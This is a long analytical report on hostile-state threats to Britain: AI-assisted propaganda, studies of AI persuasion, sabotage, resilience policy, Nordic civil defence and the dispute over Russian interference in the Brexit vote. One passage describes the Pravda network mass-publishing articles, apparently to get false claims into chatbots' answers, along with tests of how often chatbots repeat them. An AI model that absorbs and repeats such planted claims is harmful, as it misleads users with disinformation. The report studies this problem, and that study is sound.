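AI has clearly increased the quantity of propaganda. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023 its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' articles with a political slant. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

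The research groups Reset Tech and Check First found a similar jump in Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign. Its operators made 230 pieces of content in the year to June 2024, or about 19 a month. In a later eight-month period they made 587, or about 73 a month, most of them with help from AI. Neither study shows that the audience grew at a similar rate.

The evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive is mixed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it clearly persuaded people more often than human debaters did. Without those facts, it did about as well as the humans. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published later in 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues,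 tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts, increased persuasion much more, although the more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

The larger study deserves more weight, since it had about 85 times as many participants and covered more than 700 political issues. If it is right, a Russian agency would gain little from tailoring a chatbot to each reader's age, job and politics. It would do better to give everyone the same chatbot and have it make many factual claims, some of them false.

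AI can change people's minds in experiments. Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), had models argue for particular candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about ten points. These are large effects for political persuasion. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with an AI, whereas a fake account has to find strangers and keep their attention. If one in a thousand people who saw the account started a conversation with it, and each of them moved by four points, the average shift among everyone who saw it would be 0.004 points.

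Outside the laboratory, researchers have found that influence operations have little effect. In 2025 OpenAI reported that most of the operations it removed from its services had attracted few real readers. An earlier study of Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election found no measurable link between seeing their posts and changes in attitudes or votes. McCallum likewise said the Russian trolls hadn't achieved very much. However, they didn't have modern AI.

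In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in January 2026, Daniel Schroeder and colleagues warned that this could change. They described large groups of AI-run accounts that could behave like a real community, coordinate and learn which messages work. Such accounts might overcome the difficulty of getting attention, because people care what their neighbours seem to think. This is a forecast, and it will be hard to check because a successful swarm would look like ordinary users.

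Propaganda can also be aimed at chatbots. A Russian network of websites called Pravda published millions of articles in 2024, far more than its few human visitors could read, and some researchers think it aims to get Russian claims into chatbots' answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. In a later, separate test, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found disinformation in only 5% of answers. They thought chatbots mostly cited Pravda when there was little reliable coverage of a subject. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, and ordinary users are less likely than NewsGuard to ask about obscure Russian falsehoods.

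### Where states can do without AI

Much state hacking still depends on careless security. In the NCSC's annual review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of real accounts. Even state-linked hackers often used flaws that already had patches. Britain and the EU have blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for the attack on Polish energy sites. A patient person could find the sites' poorly protected firewalls without AI, though AI could have found them faster.

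By early December 2026, public evidence showed that AI had made some hacking faster and cheaper, including hacking by Chinese state groups, and had helped pro-Russian propagandists publish more. There was no public case in which a hostile state had used AI to do something in Britain that it couldn't have done otherwise. AI-assisted attacks that cut off power or food, and AI propaganda that sways large numbers of voters, were still forecasts.

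AI matters least in the cases that have brought people before British courts. Wai searched a government database he could already use at work, and the Leyton arsonists didn't need AI either. Russia and Iran could keep hiring criminals even if AI stopped improving. Nothing made public about the vans at Fairford suggests the plot there depended on AI.

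## The appeal for public resilience

In October 2026 McCallum asked ordinary organisations to act against dangers they can do something about, such as petrol, weak passwords and hired strangers. Resilience here means the ability of systems, institutions and people to resist a hostile act, absorb the damage and recover. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he divided it into three kinds. Systemic resilience concerns critical infrastructure such as power and water. Societal resilience is a population's ability to withstand attempts to distort its debates and divide it. Technological resilience mostly concerns AI. CNN reports that he worried fairly unsophisticated attackers could become more capable if governments failed to put effective "guardrails" around it.

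McCallum wanted a "team of teams" made up of government, business and the public. Farah Pandith, the Council's expert on extremism, includes AI companies, social media platforms and charities. The request, which CNN summarises as a call for "resilience and vigilance", is much clearer for some of them than for others. A power company would know roughly what to work on, but a family would learn very little about what to do.

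MI5 was already advising organisations on how to defend themselves. In 2023 the government announced the National Protective Security Authority, a part of MI5 that helps businesses and other bodies guard against national security threats. It advises on matters such as fences, staff vetting and suspicious investors.

### Why MI5 wants help

A handler can replace hired criminals cheaply, but MI5 can't expand as easily. MCAC reported that McCallum called MI5's resources "finite" in his leaked 2024 interview.

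Suppose, with invented numbers, that hostile states commission 100 acts of sabotage a year in Britain. MI5 and the police stop 80, and ten of the remaining 20 succeed. To cut successful attacks to five by investigation alone, they would have to stop 90, which means catching half of the plots they now miss, presumably the hardest to find. Better locks, cameras and backups would also cut the number to five if they reduced the success rate of the remaining 20 from a half to a quarter. These measures would keep working if the number of plots doubled, whereas investigators would need more staff.

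Reports from the public can help at an earlier stage. A handler who has to approach fifty strangers to find one arsonist risks being reported by the other forty-nine, but only if they recognise the offer as an attempt to recruit them and know whom to tell.

Protecting some targets can also push attackers towards others. Guarding a warehouse may save a particular shipment for Ukraine that a sponsor wants to destroy, but if the sponsor only wants a frightening fire in London, the arsonist can choose an unguarded building nearby. Protection therefore works best when few targets would serve the attacker's purpose, while quick recovery matters more when almost any target would.

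### A power cut caused by sabotage

In January 2026 arsonists burned electricity cables on a bridge in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households lost power in freezing weather, some for more than four days. A far-left group claimed the attack, so it isn't evidence about hostile states, but an arsonist hired by a hostile state could cause a similar blackout in a British city.

The operator can do more than anyone else to prevent a long power cut. Where several cables share one bridge, one fire can destroy the main supply and its backup together, so the best protection is a second route some distance away. This is expensive, and customers pay for it through their bills. Cameras and fences cost less. Spare parts also matter, because a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. If hackers attack, the operator needs clean copies of its software and staff who have practised switching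 equipment by hand.

Britain has a formal standard for restoring power after a shutdown of the whole grid. By 31 December 2026 the National Energy System Operator, the public body that runs Great Britain's electricity system, must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within a day and all of it within five days. Some households could still be without power for several days even if the operator meets the standard.

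During the power cut, the government and local authorities have to decide who gets help first. They can send generators to hospitals and care homes and open heated buildings. They can also send emergency alerts to every mobile phone in an area, but many phone masts can run only briefly on batteries. Police may want to gather evidence at a burnt site before engineers go in, so it helps if the two agree beforehand how long that can take.

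Ministers also have to say what they don't know. In March 2025 a fire at an electricity substation in west London cut power to nearly 67,000 customers and closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day. Counter-terrorism police led the early investigation, and many people online blamed Russia. The system operator later traced the fire to a component that had failed, most likely because moisture had got into it, and found that tests in 2018 had detected raised moisture levels. A second supply route would have helped whether the cause was an equipment fault or sabotage.

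Households can't prevent an arson attack, but they can reduce the harm it causes. A torch, a battery radio, drinking water and food that needs no cooking will get most healthy people through several days without power. Anyone who depends on medical equipment can join the Priority Services Register, a free list that network operators use to decide whom to contact and help first. Modern landlines run through the broadband router and fail without power, so neighbours may need to check on people who would once have phoned for help. If 60% of the 45,000 Berlin households could have managed alone for three days, the emergency services could have concentrated on the other 18,000.

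### What Britain has in law and policy

Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, councils, the emergency services and parts of the health service must plan for emergencies and warn the public about them. In July 2025 the government published its Resilience Action Plan, in which it promised to measure the country's resilience more regularly, involve the whole of society and strengthen the public bodies that handle crises. The plan covers floods and pandemics as well as sabotage. That is sensible, because a hospital's generator is useful in all of them, but it also means that preparations for threats from hostile states compete for money with preparations for every other danger.

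The rules on cyber security are more precise. Regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, water and healthcare, to protect their networks. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend these regulations, and MPs gave it a second reading the following January. As introduced, the Bill would also cover large data centres and outside firms that manage other organisations' computers. A hacker who breaks into one of these firms may reach hundreds of its customers. Companies would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a fuller report within 72. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Bill leaves much of the detail to later regulations, so passing it would not by itself bring most of the new duties into effect.

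Smaller organisations mostly get advice. The NCSC, which expects AI to make attacks on old infrastructure technology easier by 2028, has published guidance on resisting AI-powered attacks, according to RUSI. Households have had a government website called Prepare since May 2024. It recommends at least 2.5 to 3 litres of drinking water per person per day, or ten litres to cover cooking and washing as well. But people have to seek the website out, and those who do are probably already better prepared than most.

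Reporting a state threat is harder than it should be. MI5 has told the public to call 999 about an imminent threat or to ring the Anti-Terrorist Hotline. The police network behind the hotline also deals with hostile states, so a call about a suspected Russian proxy would reach the right people. But a teenager offered £200 by a stranger on Telegram to photograph a warehouse may not think of it as terrorism. A hotline whose name mentioned foreign states would be a cheap improvement.

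### Finland and Sweden

Finland has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and kept its civil defence system after the Cold War. It has about 50,500 shelters, with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. The authorities ask households to be able to manage alone for three days. Sweden ran its system down in the 1990s and began rebuilding it after Russia annexed Crimea. In 2018 it posted a booklet on crisis and war to every household, and in late 2024 it sent a new edition to 5.2 million of them. Swedish households are supposed to be able to cope for a week.

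These figures describe effort. A booklet that reaches 5.2 million homes may still leave most of their cupboards as they were.

Attitudes are also hard to attribute to government programmes. The share of Finns who said their country should defend itself militarily in every situation, even if the outcome looked uncertain, rose from about two thirds in 2020 to more than four in five in 2022. Finland's preparedness programmes are decades old and hardly changed in those two years, so Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the obvious cause. If so, leaflets would not produce the same attitudes in Britain, which has no border with Russia, no conscription and no memory of a Soviet invasion.

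The evidence is better for physical infrastructure. In January 2005, Storm Gudrun cut off power to about 730,000 Swedish customers, some for weeks. Sweden's parliament then made it illegal, from 2011, for network companies to let power cuts within their control last more than 24 hours. The companies buried tens of thousands of kilometres of cable. Later storms have cut off far fewer people, though few have been as violent. Although the companies were guarding against storms, a cable buried under a field is also much harder for saboteurs to burn than one on a bridge.

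The undersea power cable Estlink 2, which runs between Finland and Estonia, failed at Christmas 2024. Investigators suspected that a tanker, the *Eagle S*, had dragged its anchor across it. Repairs took about half a year, but the failure caused no blackout because both countries had other supplies. This showed systemic resilience, whether or not anyone had ordered the damage. Deterrence had been less successful, since several other Baltic cables had been damaged in the previous fifteen months.

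Societal resilience is the hardest of the three to measure. Finland regularly comes first in the Open Society Institute in Sofia's Media Literacy Index, which covered 41 countries in 2023. The index combines press freedom, education results and trust in other people, all of which may help a society resist false stories, but it doesn't measure whether Finns believe fewer of them. Sweden set up a Psychological Defence Agency in 2022 to counter foreign disinformation, but the Swedish security service has still warned that Iran recruits from local criminal gangs. A well-informed public offers little protection against such recruitment, because a hostile state needs only one person willing to take the money.

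The Nordic experience is stronger evidence for spending on backup supplies and buried cables than for sending leaflets. But leaflets are so cheap that they could be worth sending even if only one household in twenty acted on them.

### Algorithms, young people and hate

Pandith found it "refreshing" that McCallum discussed national security in terms of people, and agreed that division creates room for extremism, but she thought he left out too much. In her view, his brief remarks about "polarizing algorithms" and what they feed teenagers in their bedrooms understated how recommendation systems draw people into extremist circles. She also wanted separate resilience programmes for different age groups. He never used the word "hate", although recorded hate crimes in England and Wales rose by 7% in the year to March 2026. Religious hate crimes rose by 15% against Muslims and by 10% against Jewish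 people.

Her point about algorithms is plausible but less settled than she suggests. In a study published in 2023, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked what more than a thousand American adults watched on YouTube. The site seldom recommended extremist videos to people who didn't already subscribe to such channels, and most of the viewers already held strongly resentful views. These findings may not hold for a thirteen-year-old on a different app. British law also goes further than the speech did. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required platforms to keep the most harmful material out of children's recommended feeds. The Act also makes platforms responsible for tackling illegal foreign interference.

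The speech partly addresses young people and hate. McCallum warned about anti-immigration and anti-Muslim terrorism, though he did not use the word "hate". He also described MI5's investigation of a radicalised 13-year-old in Britain, which helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack, Anadolu Agency reported. In his 2025 speech, which Hull and Humber Chamber reprinted, he said that one in five of the previous year's 232 terrorism arrests were of children under 17. Pandith wants a plan for dealing with hate among young people before MI5 needs to open a case. Most of that work belongs to schools, parents, platforms and the police, and McCallum could have told them more about their part when he called for a team of teams.

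### Fear and suspicion

Warning the public that an attack is "highly likely" can frighten people without making them any safer, because it doesn't tell them what to do. In an American household survey that Michele Wood, Dennis Mileti and colleagues published in 2012, people prepared more when they had heard from several sources what to do, and when they had seen others doing it, than when they had only heard about the danger. The case for talking about threats in public is therefore strongest when each warning comes with instructions, but McCallum's appeal included few.

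An appeal for vigilance could also turn neighbours against people with Iranian, Chinese or Russian backgrounds, which could make some of the most likely targets of hostile states less willing to go to the police. Nationality is also a poor way to identify proxies. The man charged over the Swindon factories is British, and so are the seven suspects in the Fairford case. CNN reports that one of the seven is also Iranian.

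Most reports from the public, even well-meant ones, do not produce useful intelligence. Counter-terrorism police received nearly 31,000 in 2017 and said that about a fifth did. That is an impressive share, but the other 24,000 or more presumably included some about people who had done nothing wrong. A sensible appeal would ask people to report behaviour, such as an offer of money for photographs of a building, without reference to ethnicity. McCallum warned that hostile actors wanted to "turn us against one another", and a campaign that produced suspicion of minorities would help them do so.

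### Burnham, Brexit and the Russian trolls

Two days before the speech, Burnham said on the podcast *The Rest Is Politics* that he had asked on arriving in Downing Street whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 Brexit referendum, and had received "the clear answer that yes, there was" interference. He argued that Britain should be more open about foreign attempts to influence its elections, according to The News International's *Russia interfered in 2016 Brexit referendum, Andy Burnham says* (2026). CNA's *UK PM Burnham says Russia interfered in 2016 Brexit vote* (2026) reported that Russia had earlier denied meddling in the vote and said Britain was gripped by anti-Russian hysteria.

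Supporters of Brexit took Burnham's claim of interference as an attack on the result. Boris Johnson, who became Foreign Secretary soon after the referendum and later Prime Minister, said the security services had told him there was "no evidence of any successful interference", and that either they had changed their view or Burnham was lying. But the two statements could both be true, because Burnham had said only that interference took place. Snell (2026) points out in *On Russia, Brexit and an inability to talk to the public* that Johnson changed the question by using the word "successful".

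The government narrowed the claim the next day. Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, said Russia had tried to interfere in the Brexit vote and failed (Self, 2026, *Russian attempts to interfere in Brexit vote failed, Foreign Office minister says*). Downing Street said Burnham did not think the interference had affected the result (PoliticsHome, 2026, *Andy Burnham Says Brexit Result Was Legitimate Despite Russian Interference*).

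Reporters then asked McCallum. *MI5 chief confirms Russian interference in Brexit referendum* (Black, 2026), a Liberal Democrat councillor's blog post that reproduces an *Independent* report, quotes his answer at length. He said there was "a really important difference between interference attempted and outcome swayed". He said Russian state media had "come in pretty strongly" around the referendum and that trolls and bots had attempted some interference, but that this was already on the public record. He agreed strongly with Burnham about the 2019 general election, in which hackers had stolen and leaked documents. But he worried that several more days of argument would delight trolls whose work had been unimpressive, and make them "look 10ft tall". The full answer is milder than the near-rebuke Adler heard in it, because McCallum confirmed the facts behind Burnham's remarks.

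The argument continued the next day, when Burnham repeated his claim in the House of Commons and accused the Conservatives of wanting to "look in the other direction" (Mahmood, 2026, *Andy Burnham doubles down on claims about Russian interference in Brexit*).

Snell, a former British diplomat, objects that nobody in government knows whether the interference worked. The Intelligence and Security Committee's Russia report found that the government "had not seen or sought evidence" of successful interference. When the Committee first asked for written evidence, MI5 sent six lines of text. The Committee wanted a proper assessment of the referendum, but Johnson's government replied in 2020 that none was necessary. The lack of evidence is a weak reason to think the interference failed, because the government didn't look for any. McCallum's word "unimpressiveness" describes the trolls' efforts better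 than their effect, which the government hadn't measured.

Leave won by about 1.27 million votes out of 33.6 million, so Russia would have had to switch some 635,000 people from Remain, or 1.9% of all voters, to change the result. In one of the few attempts at an estimate, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and colleagues calculated that automated Twitter accounts might have added 1.76 percentage points to the Leave vote, slightly less than the swing required. That figure covers all bots, not just Russian ones, and depends on the doubtful assumption that changes in what people tweet translate into votes. Russian interference looks very unlikely to have decided the referendum, though a serious inquiry in 2017 could have reached that conclusion with much more authority than anyone can now.

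McCallum's argument about overstating interference doesn't depend on the exact figure. A troll's post may reach a few thousand people, but when a prime minister and a former one row about interference, millions hear that a foreign power may have chosen the result. Influence operators know this. On the eve of the 2018 American midterm elections, people claiming to speak for Russia's best-known troll factory boasted that they had thousands of fake accounts and could sway the vote. Facebook found little evidence to support the boast and later called the tactic "perception hacking".

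The same reasoning could excuse saying nothing, but voters who learn years later that officials never investigated have good reason to distrust the next reassurance. The Morning Star's complaint that people treat security chiefs as neutral when they say things that would sound partisan from a politician also has some merit. McCallum was commenting, however carefully, on a live dispute between parties. A government that wanted to be open without helping the trolls could publish, soon after each election, what foreign states had attempted, how many people they reached and what remained unknown, which would also give ministers less reason to reveal it on a podcast ten years later.
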